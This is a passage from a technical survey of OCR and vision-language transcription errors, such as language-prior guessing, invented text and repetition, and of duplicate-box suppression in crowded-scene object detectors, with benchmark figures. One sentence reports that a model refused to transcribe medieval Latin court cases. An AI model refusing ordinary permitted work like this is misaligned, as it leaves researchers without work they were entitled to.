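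*DeepScribe* (Williams, Su and colleagues, 2023) reports a simpler comparison on photographs of cuneiform clay tablets. The right sign was among the classifier's first five guesses 89 per cent of the time when it received correctly boxed signs, and 80 per cent of the time when the full pipeline had to find the signs first. This nine-point loss is easier to interpret than a difference between two SpACER scores, because scoring signs one by one leaves less room for an error in one place to cancel an error elsewhere.

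### Other newspapers and newer models

The page-sized boxes also occur outside *The Spiritualist*. Bourne and colleagues ran the same five layout models on two other newspaper collections, where PP-DocLayout-M and PP-DocLayout-S had Trespass values between 0.29 and 0.55. Both had a value of 0.09 on DocLayNet, a large collection of documents in many formats, so an engineer who tested them only there would have little reason to expect the failure on newspapers. Nobody repeated the full experiment, with recognisers, on these collections.

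The poor results of the end-to-end models are harder to generalise, because results on current benchmarks differ. Li and colleagues compiled scores as of October 2026 on OmniDocBench, a set of 1,651 document pages. TeleOCR, which finds regions first and then reads each one with a vision-language model, led with 96.91 out of 100. OvisOCR2, which generates the whole page at once, was second with 96.47, ahead of three other systems that read region by region. Its text score was marginally the best of the eight systems compared (97.35 against 97.33 for TeleOCR), and its reading order was also the best. TeleOCR's overall lead comes from tables. The overall score excludes reading order, so benchmark users have to check it separately.

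Older pipelines do worse on these documents. PP-StructureV3 is a pipeline from the same toolkit as PaddleOCR. On scanned copies of pages from an earlier version of OmniDocBench, it scored 84.68, while OvisOCR2 scored 93.77. When the pages were photographed at an angle, PP-StructureV3 scored 37.98 and OvisOCR2 scored 90.33.

Part of the conflict probably comes from the models' ages, since olmOCR and Granite-Docling date from 2025 and OvisOCR2 came out in July 2026. The material also differs, because the newspaper pages are degraded and have complicated layouts. Vision-language models can read old newsprint. Bourne (2025) used Pixtral 12B on nineteenth-century English newspapers and periodicals and reported a median CER of 1 per cent, a fifth of the next best system's. The labels for that collection covered text accuracy but not layout, so the result is consistent with olmOCR's low error on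 correct regions but is weak evidence about performance on whole pages.

Order-blind scoring is still used for newer models. *CC-OCR v2* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 vision-language models and scored recognition by counting matching items regardless of order. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94 on recognition but 67 on parsing, a separate set of tasks. Parsing covers formulas, tables and molecular diagrams as well as reading order and document structure, so the 27-point difference does not measure layout errors alone.

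## Vision-language models that read a page or guess it

On the newspaper pages, end-to-end models left out phrases and sentences but showed no sign of inventing any. On other documents, vision-language models do invent text. When the print is faint, tiny or oddly spelled, they can write a fluent sentence that the page doesn't support, and someone who has only the transcription can't tell that it's wrong. The decomposition assumption here is that a page divides into a limited number of patches, none of which holds more detail than the model can keep. When a patch does hold more, the model uses its language prior to fill in what was lost.

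### From page to text

A vision-language model transcribes a page in four steps.

1. A vision encoder divides the image into small square patches and turns each one into a vector.
2. Another layer merges neighbouring vectors into a smaller number of *visual tokens*.
3. A language model takes in the visual tokens and an instruction, and gives a probability to every possible next text token (a short word or part of a word).
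4. The model usually outputs the most probable token, adds it to the text so far, and returns to step 3 until it outputs an end marker.

If $v$ stands for the visual tokens and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the text tokens, the probability of a transcription is

$$P(y \mid v) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, v).$$

A vision-language model predicts each token from the text so far as well as from the image. Earlier attention decoders, which read single words, worked the same way and had trouble with words outside their training vocabulary. A vision-language model is trained on far more text, so its predictions also depend on which whole sentences are likely.

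Step 2 can discard detail that the model needs. In *State-Conditioned Visual Evidence Retrieval for Fine-Grained Perception in Document Vision-Language Models*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) halved the width and height of document images, which left about a quarter of the visual tokens. The text score of one model, MonkeyOCR-Pro, fell from 92.0 to 77.3 out of 100. They then added a component that draws on the unmerged vectors before the model generates each new token, and the score on the same small images rose to 91.3. Most of the missing detail was therefore probably still present before the merging, although training the new component may account for part of the gain.

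### When the prior outweighs the image

DeepSeek-OCR is designed to store a page in as few as 64 visual tokens. In an example from *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, someone had swapped the l and the y of "already" on a page, and the model transcribed the resulting "has ayreadl" as "has already".

Bayes' theorem shows how this can happen. For an image $x$, the odds between the two readings are

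$$\frac{P(\text{already} \mid x)}{P(\text{ayreadl} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{already})}{P(x \mid \text{ayreadl})} \times \frac{P(\text{already})}{P(\text{ayreadl})}.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that after "has" the prior probability of "already" is 0.01 and that of "ayreadl", the string actually printed, is one in a billion. The prior odds are then 10 million to 1 for "already". In a blurred image, each of the two swapped letters might fit "ayreadl" 20 times better than "already", so the image favours "ayreadl" by 20 × 20 = 400 to 1. The combined odds are still 25,000 to 1 for "already". In a sharp image, each letter might fit 10,000 times better. The image then favours "ayreadl" by 100 million to 1, and the combined odds are 10 to 1 for the correct reading.

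With no usable visual evidence, the first ratio is 1 and the prior alone determines the output. The network doesn't calculate the two ratios separately, so investigators have to change the text or remove the image to see how much the prior contributed to a word.

### Altered text on a compressed page

*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* tests DeepSeek-OCR on the text of 112 English pages, changed in several ways, with each version printed as a clean image. The model ran in three modes, of which Tiny uses the fewest visual tokens and Base the most. The table gives the average precision in per cent.

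| Text on the page | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.0 | 95.2 | 97.9 |
| Key words replaced by absurd ones | 76.8 | 91.6 | 97.3 |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78.1 | 88.1 | 93.8 |
| All letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.7 | 86.6 | 94.0 |
| Random strings of 2 to 10 letters | 19.8 | 42.1 | 61.7 |

With enough visual tokens, absurd words barely affected DeepSeek-OCR. Its Base mode lost 0.6 points on sentences in which "published" was replaced with "breadboxed" and "Speaker" with "Squeaker". It lost about 4 points on misspellings, so its prior about spelling seems stronger than its prior about meaning. DeepSeek-OCR also sometimes corrected a misspelling to the wrong word, reading "eepetadr", a shuffled "repeated", as "expected".

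The researchers then ran ordinary and random text through other systems. PaddleOCR-v5, a pipeline that finds lines of text and then reads them, scored 94.4 per cent on ordinary text and 89.5 per cent on random text, so the random letters were legible. Of nine other end-to-end models, seven lost between 38 and 60 points. The other two, both versions of MonkeyOCR, lost 25 and 17, so the researchers' conclusion that all end-to-end models collapse on random text is too strong.

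The other pipeline, MinerU, scored under 10 per cent, and did so on the ordinary text too, so a language prior was not the cause. Its detection stage had drawn one box around the whole image, much as two of the layout models did on *The Spiritualist*.

The researchers infer that most of DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy in its compressed modes comes from language rather than vision. The results show that it needs ordinary language to score 88 per cent, but not that it guessed 68 of those points, because random strings are also harder for reasons that have little to do with guessing. They mix capital and small letters, and if precision counts whole words, one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. At an average length of six letters, Base mode's 61.7 per cent would then correspond to about 92 per cent of letters read correctly.

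Another of their tests is better evidence of guessing. They had GPT-5.1 write five stories, lengthened each by repeating it, and put increasing amounts of text into a single image. At 2,500 text tokens, Base mode copied the opening of one story almost perfectly. At 3,000, it began with a sentence about the growth of the Internet that was not in the story. At 4,000, it repeated a phrase about a long, narrow hallway, and at 8,000 it wrote that the text was a placeholder for an image. By then, each visual token would have had to represent a lot of text, and the model was writing almost entirely from its prior.

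### Greek and Arabic editions

*Reading or Guessing?* compares five vision-language models with two traditional recognisers, Tesseract and Kraken, on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. Both recognisers read a line without generating it token by token. The Kraken models were trained on the same kinds of edition, and Tesseract mainly on artificial or modern print.

The researchers tested all seven systems on scans of real books. They also printed pages of altered text and scored the output against that text. In the most severe alteration, a program shuffled all the letters of each sentence among its words. The first two columns of figures give the median character error rate (CER) on the scans, in per cent, and the last two give the percentage points that this shuffling added to the CER.

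| System | Greek scans | Arabic scans | Greek, added by shuffling | Arabic, added by shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Tesseract | 7.5 | 24.6 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | 4.1 | 15.4 | 12.6 | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 6.7 | 20.8 | 12.6 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 8.0 | 17.6 | 42.5 | 26.2 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 6.4 | 10.5 | 17.1 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.1 | 11.3 | 16.9 | 10.6 |

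On the scans, Kraken is the best or equal best system in both Greek and Arabic, but Tesseract is worse than most of the vision-language models, so accuracy there doesn't separate the two kinds of system. When the letters were shuffled, every vision-language model lost more accuracy than either traditional recogniser in both languages. Changing only the order of the words raised error by at most 0.6 points in Greek and 1.7 in Arabic. This agrees with the results for DeepSeek-OCR's Base mode, which also coped much better with strange sentences than with strange spellings.

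Systems with the same CER can also make different kinds of errors. Kraken and LightOnOCR-1B both had a median CER of 4.1 per cent on the Greek scans, but Kraken read 53 per cent of the lines without error and LightOnOCR-1B only 27 per cent. A spelling checker won't find an error that produces another real word. When a vision-language model got the letters of an Arabic word wrong, it wrote another real word 45 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for Kraken and 34 per cent for Tesseract.

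Three kinds of failure occurred only in the vision-language models:

- *Repetition collapse*, in which the model writes the same token at least five times in a row and may continue until it reaches its length limit. It affected one of the 90 Greek pages for olmOCR-2-7B, and between 0.1 and 1.5 per cent of Arabic lines for the five models.
- *Stray markup*, such as formatting codes for web pages or formulas. LightOnOCR-1B added it to 6.7 per cent of Greek pages.
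- *Wrong-script output*, in which Latin letters appear in an Arabic line. All five models produced it, on 0.1 to 2.7 per cent of lines.

These failures are rare, but a single one can produce an enormous error rate. The 49 Arabic lines on which LightOnOCR-1B repeated itself had an average CER of 6,894 per cent and raised its mean over all the Arabic lines from 234 to 335 per cent. The researchers therefore reported medians. A CTC recogniser can't fail in this way because it outputs at most one symbol per frame, whereas a language model can continue until it outputs the end marker.

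### Whether unfamiliar text is simply harder

A model that does badly on shuffled letters may be correcting them towards real words, or it may just be bad at reading unfamiliar strings. *Reading or Guessing?* acknowledges that its error rates fit either explanation. But the two explanations predict different wrong answers, and Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) examined the wrong answers of 15 systems in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* They changed about 5 per cent of the characters on each page. In different versions, they scrambled the inner letters of words ("sdanartd" for "standard"), substituted look-alike letters, or replaced whole words with random letters.

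When GPT-5.4-mini misread a scrambled English word, it gave the exact original word 24 per cent of the time. olmOCR-2-7B did so 59 per cent of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash, Tesseract and docTR (another traditional recogniser) never did. These percentages are shares of each system's errors, though Lee and colleagues sometimes describe them as shares of all scrambled words. GPT-5.4-mini misread only 3.4 per cent of the scrambled words, so it restored fewer than one in a hundred.

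The random strings give a better test. If the prior is pulling the output towards real words, scrambled words should cause more errors than random strings, because each is close to a familiar word. If unfamiliarity were the whole problem, the random strings should be worse, since they resemble no word. In English, scrambled words were worse for 14 of the 15 systems. GPT-5.4-mini's word error rate rose by 1.94 points on pages with scrambled words and by 0.59 points on pages with random strings. The first increase is more than three times the second. The scrambled pages had more altered words (7.3 against 4.1 per cent), but that would explain less than a twofold difference.

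A smaller test suggests how much each explanation contributes. Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on a page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model copied 96 per cent of ordinary words exactly, 76 per cent of random strings and 69 per cent of scrambled words. It restored the original word for 4.9 per cent of the scrambled words and none of the random strings. So both explanations are partly right, but exact restoration accounts for fewer of this model's errors than the general difficulty of unfamiliar strings. The print doesn't explain that difficulty, because none of the three changes raised Tesseract's word error rate on full English pages by more than 0.7 points. The difficulty could come from the language model or from a vision encoder that has learned what common words look like, and these tests can't separate the two.

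The Bayesian account also fits the difference between short and long words. Qwen3-VL-4B restored 8 to 10 per cent of scrambled words with four to six letters, and none with eight or more. Scrambling a long word misplaces more letters, and each misplaced letter is evidence against the original word.

Lee and colleagues also found that, in many of the layers they checked, Qwen3-VL-4B attended more to a scrambled word than to the same word spelled normally, so the model had detected the change. They then compared its internal vectors for the scrambled and the normal page. Of the 20 words the model restored, 19 were in the quarter of cases where the last-layer vectors differed least. They interpret this similarity as the trigger for rewriting. But the last layer directly determines the next token, so if the model is about to write "already" in both cases, its vectors there will be similar anyway.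 The comparison may therefore largely restate that the model wrote the same word for both pages.

The altered words also made Qwen3-VL-4B worse at reading the rest of the page. It misread 0.4 per cent of words on the original pages and 2.9 per cent of the *unaltered* words on pages that also contained scrambled words. An editor who checked only the odd-looking words would miss these errors. Gemini 3 Flash's error rate barely changed (0.35 to 0.41 per cent), so a vision-language model doesn't have to fail this way.

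### How much the image contributes to a word

*Reading or Guessing?* also measures dependence on the image directly. The researchers take a model's own transcription and, for each token $t$, calculate its *image gain*,

$$\text{gain}(t) = \log P(t \mid \text{image, text so far}) - \log P(t \mid \text{text so far}).$$

If a token has a probability of 0.9 with the image and 0.3 without it, the gain is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. A gain near zero means the model would have been about as likely to write the token without the image.

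A wrong word that came from the prior should therefore have a low gain. For three of the models, the researchers could compare the gains of wrong words with those of small errors that leave the basic letters right, such as a wrong accent. The table gives the median gains.

| Model | Greek, small errors | Greek, wrong words | Arabic, small errors | Arabic, wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 1.88 | 2.04 | 2.31 | 1.48 |
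| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.40 | 0.17 | 4.44 | 3.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.30 | 1.97 | 3.46 | 2.50 |

In Greek, olmOCR-2-7B fit the expectation that the image would raise the probability of wrong words less than that of small errors. The image made its typical wrong word only about 1.2 times as probable. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite pattern. Comparisons within the same page confirmed both differences and found no clear difference for Qwen3-VL-2B. In Arabic, wrong words had a lower median gain than small errors for all three models, though the researchers treat this only as a description.

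So two models can make the same kind of fluent error for different reasons. Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong Greek words seem to come mostly from misreading the image. Latin letters in place of Greek ones had the highest gains, between 4.1 and 5.7, which suggests confusion between letters that look alike, such as the Greek and Latin capital A. In Arabic, two of the three models had a gain below 0.2 for Latin letters, so the page had almost no influence on those letters.

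Image gain has limits as a diagnosis. It is measured given the text already written, so if the image leads a model to write the first half of a wrong word, the second half may be predictable from the first and have a low gain. A low gain also isn't a warning sign in itself. Qwen3-VL-8B's correct Greek tokens had a median gain of 0.45, lower than that of its errors, because much of a correct text is easy to predict.

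### Remedies that work in one script

If models rely too much on the prior, it should help to strengthen the image's influence while they write. M3ID, one of the methods that *Reading or Guessing?* tests, replaces the score of each possible token with

$$\log P(t \mid \text{image, text so far}) + w \cdot \text{gain}(t).$$

This favours tokens that the image makes more probable. The weight $w$ grows to 0.5 over about the first 20 tokens. Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD) is similar, but its comparison uses a noisy copy of the image instead of no image.

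The researchers also tried forbidding every token with letters outside the expected script, and having Qwen3-VL-8B correct a finished transcription without seeing the page. The table gives the change in median CER, in percentage points, for the two Qwen models. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Greek, 2B | Greek, 8B | Arabic, 2B | Arabic, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3ID | −1.06 | −1.73 | +7.76 | +2.91 |
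| VCD | +0.25 | +0.13 | −2.95 | −0.50 |
| Only the expected script | +74.7 | +62.1 | +0.09 | +0.11 |
| Text-only correction | −0.28 | −0.02 | +0.87 | +2.38 |

M3ID helped in Greek and did harm in Arabic, while VCD helped in Arabic and made no clear difference in Greek. The image gains suggested the opposite for M3ID. In Greek, Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong words had a higher gain than its correct ones, so M3ID, which rewards gain, should have made it worse. In Arabic, its wrong words had a lower gain than its correct ones (2.50 against 4.12), so M3ID should have helped. Median gains for tokens a model has already written may be weak evidence of the alternatives it had at each step, and they clearly don't reliably predict which remedy will help.

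Restricting both Qwen models to Greek-compatible tokens ruined their Greek output. One reason may be that the 2B model has only 769 such tokens, compared with 4,197 for Arabic. This can't be the full explanation, because DeepSeek-OCR has 3,426 Arabic-compatible tokens and its CER still rose by 79 points when it was restricted to them.

Text-only correction improved the output of four of the seven systems in Greek, most of all Tesseract's, and worsened that of six of the seven in Arabic. Even where it helps, the corrector uses its own expectations about language to revise text already shaped by the recogniser's, and it adds no evidence from the page. Correctors that also receive the image may do better. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026) describes earlier work on historical German city directories in which correction using the image beat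 text-only correction and brought the CER below 1 per cent.

Lee and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, which was to tell the model to copy everything exactly and correct nothing. With this instruction, scrambled words raised Qwen3-VL-4B's word error rate by 1.07 points instead of 2.04. However, the instruction also raised the error rate on clean pages from 0.29 to 0.66 per cent, so it is worth using only on documents likely to contain odd spellings.

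### Names in an archive

How much harm a plausible error does depends on what the document is used for. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 18 system configurations on 175 pages from the archives of the Uruguayan military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Investigators use these archives to establish what happened to victims. Most of the pages are typewritten reports, scanned from microfilm in pure black and white. The researchers tested only models they could run on their own computers. The table shows the CER, in per cent, for five of the configurations.

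| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning mode | Vision-language model | 1.7 | 11.2 |
| Surya-OCR | Vision-language model | 4.0 | 8.9 |
| docTR | Traditional | 5.7 | 10.2 |
| PP-OCRv5 | Traditional | 8.2 | 10.9 |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 11.9 | 20.9 |

On a typical page, Qwen 3.6 made less than a third as many character errors as docTR, but its mean error was slightly higher because it failed badly on a few pages. Some models skipped large parts of a page. Others got stuck repeating the same output, often at a long row of dots on a typewritten form, where the pattern is easy to continue indefinitely.

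Gardella and colleagues found other errors that hardly affect the CER. Models corrected misspellings inconsistently. Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas" (a misspelling of the Spanish for "bees") but left "permamentes" unchanged. The prompt told models to write "[ilegible]" where there was no readable text, but in one such area of the scan, most wrote plausible words instead, and the words differed from model to model. Bayes' theorem predicts this when the image provides no evidence and each model has its own prior.

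In the most serious errors, models added people to lists of names or replaced one person or country with another. The print was clearly legible in most of these cases, so blurred scans don't explain most of them. Changing all six letters of a surname on a 2,000-character page adds only 0.3 percentage points to the CER, but it may put the wrong person in a police report.

Gardella and colleagues collected examples but did not count how often each kind of error occurred, so it is unclear whether vision-language models get more names wrong than Tesseract, which garbles many more words overall. Garbled names are at least easier to notice, and a researcher who notices one can check the scan.

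### Newer and larger models

Most of the models in these tests are small, but larger ones can copy clean print almost perfectly. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 correctly transcribed 99.9 per cent of the words on computer-generated pages. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, got 99.4 per cent right overall but only 92.7 per cent of the words that mattered most for the task. Some errors in that study were in strings of digits, which a language prior can't help with.

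Vision-language models are less reliable on difficult pages. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) describes a December 2025 test on handwritten Latin court cases. GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 invented transcriptions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to transcribe the cases. Gemini 3 Pro produced acceptable transcriptions of three cases, returned nothing for two, and gave the wrong number of lines for nine.

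In *PP-OCRv6*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models invent text when they read images. GPT-5.5 gave correct output without invented content for 78 per cent of the images and Kimi K2.6 for 85 per cent. The best version of PP-OCRv6, Baidu's detect-then-read pipeline, reached 93 per cent. The team built both the test and the winning system, so the gap may differ on other tests. They argue, plausibly, that PP-OCRv6 does better because it uses only a CTC decoder when it reads, although it trains with a decoder that works partly as a language model. PP-OCRv6 still failed on 7 per cent of the images, so a pipeline of this kind isn't free of such errors.

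*Hawkeye* (2026) tests barely legible text and includes GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in any of these studies. The large commercial models rarely fell into repetition, but they sometimes returned nothing. On the smallest frames, GPT-5 left up to 14.5 per cent blank and GPT-6 Astra 7.4 per cent. A blank counts as an omission in the CER, but it is much better for an archive than an invented name.

*Hawkeye* also shows that training can reduce the number of words a model invents without making it miss more of the real ones. After further training on hard images, Qwen3-VL-8B read 70 per cent of the words in a set of video frames correctly, up from 61. The number of words it added for each real word fell from 1.26 to 0.60. Much of the added text came from a few runaway repetitions, so the typical frame probably improved less than these averages suggest.

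## Detecting objects in crowded scenes

People in a busy street overlap more than letters on a page do, so a program that lists them has to decide whether two overlapping shapes are two people or one. Many object detectors, including the RetinaNet model from the digit tests, assume that two boxes covering nearly the same area show the same object, which is wrong when one person stands just behind another.

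### Removing duplicate boxes

A typical box detector works in three steps.

1. It proposes many candidate boxes, usually several for each object.
2. A network adjusts the edges of each box and gives it a score for each class, such as "person" or "car".
3. *Non-maximum suppression* (NMS) removes the duplicates. The program keeps the box with the highest score and deletes every other box of that class that overlaps it by more than a set threshold. It then does the same with the highest-scoring box among those that are left, and so on.

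The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), as in the newspaper tests:

$$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}.$$

The intersection over union (IoU) of two boxes is 0 if they do not overlap and 1 if they are identical. If two overlapping boxes are level, with the same height and the same width $w$, and one is a distance $d$ to the right of the other, their IoU is $(w-d)/(w+d)$.

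Suppose that two people stand close together and the network proposes four boxes, each 100 pixels wide. The numbers are invented.

| Box | Person | Left edge | Score | IoU with box A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | 100 | 0.95 | 1 |
| B | Right | 125 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| C | Left | 85 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| D | Right | 115 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the suppression step keeps box A and deletes the other three. This causes a merge error. The person on the right is missing from the output, even though the network found that person and gave box B a score of 0.90.

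With a threshold of 0.7, box A deletes only C and D, and the output is correct. With a threshold of 0.8, box C also remains, because it overlaps A by only 0.74 and B by only 0.43. The output then has three boxes for two people, which is a split error. A threshold of 0.7 works here only because the duplicates overlap more than the two people do. In a tighter crowd, the people may overlap more than the duplicates, and then no threshold gives the correct output.

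### What suppression costs in a real crowd

*CrowdHuman* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) collected about 24,000 web images of crowds. An average image has 22.6 people and 2.40 pairs of people whose boxes overlap at an IoU above 0.5. COCO, the usual collection of everyday photographs for testing detectors, has only 0.02 such pairs per image, so a detector can do well on COCO while handling overlap badly. CrowdHuman's annotators drew each box around the whole body and estimated the hidden parts, so the ground truth is least certain where people overlap most.

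In *NMS by Representative Region*, Huang, Ge and colleagues (2020) calculated what NMS would do to a perfect detector, one that outputs exactly one correct box for each of the 99,481 people in the validation images. At a threshold of 0.5, only 90,232 boxes remain, a loss of 9.3 per cent. At 0.7 the loss is about 1 per cent. But at that threshold, a real detector, Faster R-CNN, leaves about 150,000 boxes with a score above 0.5, or some 50,000 more than there are people. (The paper prints 15,000, which its own arithmetic rules out.)

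In *Detection in Crowded Scenes*, Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) varied only the threshold for a version of Faster R-CNN and evaluated the results with two metrics. *Average precision* (AP) is the area under the curve of precision (the share of boxes that are correct) against recall (the share of objects found), with all boxes ranked by confidence score. A perfect detector has an AP of 100. The *miss rate* is the percentage of people missed, averaged over several limits on the number of false boxes per image, so confident duplicates raise it sharply.

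| NMS threshold | AP | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 72.3 | 48.5 |
| 0.4 | 80.7 | 44.6 |
| 0.5 | 85.8 | 42.9 |
| 0.6 | 88.1 | 45.4 |
| 0.7 | 87.1 | 56.5 |
| 0.8 | 82.8 | 68.5 |

AP is highest at a threshold of 0.6 and the miss rate is lowest at 0.5, so the choice depends on whether missed people or false boxes do more harm.

At the usual threshold of 0.5, the detector found 85.0 per cent of the people who stood apart but only 64.9 per cent of those whose box overlapped another person's with an IoU above 0.5. *ODAM* (2023) reports similar gaps for Faster R-CNN (83.6 and 64.2 per cent) and FCOS (79.0 and 61.6 per cent), which predicts a box directly at each location in the image.

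The numbers don't support blaming NMS for the whole gap. NMS deletes 9,249 people from the perfect detector's output, but Chu and colleagues' real detector missed only 7,311 overlapping people, including those whose scores were too low. Having several candidate boxes for each person probably helps. A fifth box in the example above, with its left edge at 135, would overlap box A by only 0.48, so it would survive and still be close enough to the right person to count as correct. The perfect-detector calculation is therefore not an upper limit for real detectors, although *What Makes for End-to-End Object Detection?* (2020) treats a similar figure, a recall of 95 per cent, as one.

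Changing only the suppression rule is a better way to measure the damage done by non-maximum suppression (NMS). Huang and colleagues trained a detector to predict two boxes per person, one for the whole body and one for the visible part, and then applied NMS to the visible parts. In one of their examples, two people's full boxes have an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.63, while their visible parts have an IoU of 0.18. Replacing ordinary NMS with this rule raised recall from 88.6 to 93.3 per cent and average precision (AP) from 85.6 to 89.3.

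Chu and colleagues also changed the network. Each candidate predicts up to two people, and the detector does not delete one box for overlapping another from the same candidate. Recall for overlapping people rose from 64.9 to 74.6 per cent. The design still assumes a limit on how many people each candidate contains, but the limit is now two instead of one.

Some of the people a detector misses are already covered by its candidate boxes. Zhou and Jia (2026), in *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors*, left Faster R-CNN unchanged and trained a small classifier to rescore its candidate boxes. Of 7,246 people in 319 CrowdHuman images, the detector's normal output matched 5,684 and the rescored output matched 6,004, with almost the same number of unmatched boxes. The rescored output included 430 people whom the normal output had missed. The network had therefore proposed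 a usable box for more than a quarter of the 1,562 missed people, but later steps had discarded it. The rescored output also lost 110 people whom the normal output had found, leaving a net gain of 320.

### Matching queries to objects

In *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) removed the suppression step. Their detector, DETR, uses a fixed set of 100 learned vectors called *object queries*. Several layers of attention update each query with information from the image and from the other queries. DETR then turns each query into either one box with a class or the label "no object".

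During training, an algorithm pairs the queries with the true objects, one to one. If $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the true objects, padded with "no object" until there are as many as queries, and $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_N$ are the queries' outputs, it picks the pairing $\sigma$ with the lowest total cost:

$$\hat\sigma = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}\big(y_i, \hat y_{\sigma(i)}\big).$$

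A query and an object are a good match if the query gives the right class a high probability and its box lies close to the object. Training then teaches every unmatched query to predict "no object". A second box for the same person therefore counts as an error, whereas a conventional detector learns to give several boxes per person high scores and relies on NMS to remove the extras.

The queries avoid duplicates by exchanging information. When Carion and colleagues applied non-maximum suppression (NMS) to the output of the first attention layer, average precision (AP) rose because the queries had not yet exchanged information. At the last layers, NMS slightly lowered AP because it removed correct boxes.

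DETR cannot output more than 100 objects. To test it near that limit, its designers copied a picture of one object into every cell of a 10 × 10 grid and blanked out cells at random, repeating this 100 times for each number of objects. This changed the number of objects but not their size. DETR found every object when up to about 50 were visible, but missed more and more beyond that. With all 100 visible, it found only 30 on average, fewer than it found with 50 visible.

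The hard limit can't explain this result, since there were enough queries for every object. Carion and colleagues think DETR probably did worse because the images looked very different from the training data. COCO images contain 7 objects on average and at most 63, and few contain many objects of just one class. They acknowledge that the test can't separate the effect of the grid's odd appearance from the effect of the number of objects in it. DETR can sometimes handle more objects than it saw in training, since it found all 24 giraffes in an artificial image when no training image had more than 13. Testing versions of DETR with different numbers of queries on the same grids would show whether the drop depends on that number.

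### Query-based detectors on CrowdHuman

The original DETR did worse in crowds, although a detector without NMS might be expected to do better. The table shows AP at an IoU of 0.5 and recall, both in per cent. The results for FCOS and DETR come from *End-to-End Object Detection with Fully Convolutional Network* (2020), those for DDQ from *Ranking-based Adaptive Query Generation for DETRs in Crowded Pedestrian Detection* (2023), and the rest from *Efficient DETR* (2021).

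| Detector | Duplicate removal | AP | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | NMS | 85.0 | 90.2 |
| FCOS | NMS | 86.1 | 94.2 |
| DETR | Learned | 72.8 | 82.7 |
| Deformable DETR, 400 queries | Learned | 86.7 | 92.5 |
| Efficient DETR, 100 queries | Learned | 90.8 | 97.9 |
| DDQ, 900 queries | Learned, with NMS on the queries | 93.8 | 98.7 |

A shortage of queries did not cause DETR's poor performance. Even 100 queries far exceed the average of 22.6 people per image, and *Efficient DETR* reports an AP of only 66.1 for DETR with 400 queries. *Selecting Learnable Training Samples is All DETRs Need in Crowded Pedestrian Detection* (2023) describes two earlier studies that found too many false boxes and attributed them to the attention layers' failure to separate pedestrians from the background. The Efficient DETR model performed equally well with 100 and 400 queries. It picks its starting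 queries from predictions made across the image, so good starting points may matter more than the number of queries.

The detectors in the table differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of NMS. *What Makes for End-to-End Object Detection?* comes closer by retraining FCOS and RetinaNet, which both normally need NMS, with one prediction matched to each person. Their recall without NMS was 97.6 and 98.1 per cent, and adding NMS made the retrained versions worse.

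Learned removal still leaves some duplicates. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Order Matters*, added NMS to an improved Deformable DETR on CrowdHuman. AP was 46.5 without NMS, 46.2 with a threshold of 0.7, and 46.7 with a threshold of 0.8. (These scores are lower than those in the table, probably because the metric also requires much closer boxes.) The old trade-off remains, but it now amounts to a few tenths of a point. DDQ has brought suppression back inside the network, removing overlapping queries before the final output.

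### Sorting the errors by type

Average precision alone doesn't show which kinds of error a detector makes. *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, 2012) sorted false positives (boxes that match no object) into four causes: a badly placed box, confusion with a similar class, confusion with a dissimilar class, and background mistaken for an object. This breakdown did not cover missed objects, and it depended on how many of the highest-scoring errors the investigator included.

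*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that assigns each false or missing box to one of six error types and has a correction for each type.

| Error type | Definition | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | Change the class |
| Localisation | Right class, but an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | Move the box to the true position |
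| Both | Wrong class and an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | Delete the box |
| Duplicate | Would be correct, but a higher-scoring box has already matched the object | Delete the box |
| Background | IoU of at most 0.1 with every object | Delete the box |
| Missed | No box for the object, and no classification or localisation error to account for it | Leave the object out of the total |

To measure one type, TIDE corrects all errors of that type in the detector's original output and records the gain in AP:

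$$\Delta\text{AP}_o = \text{AP}_o - \text{AP}.$$

It then restores the original output before it corrects the next type. This is stage substitution applied to kinds of error instead of stages.

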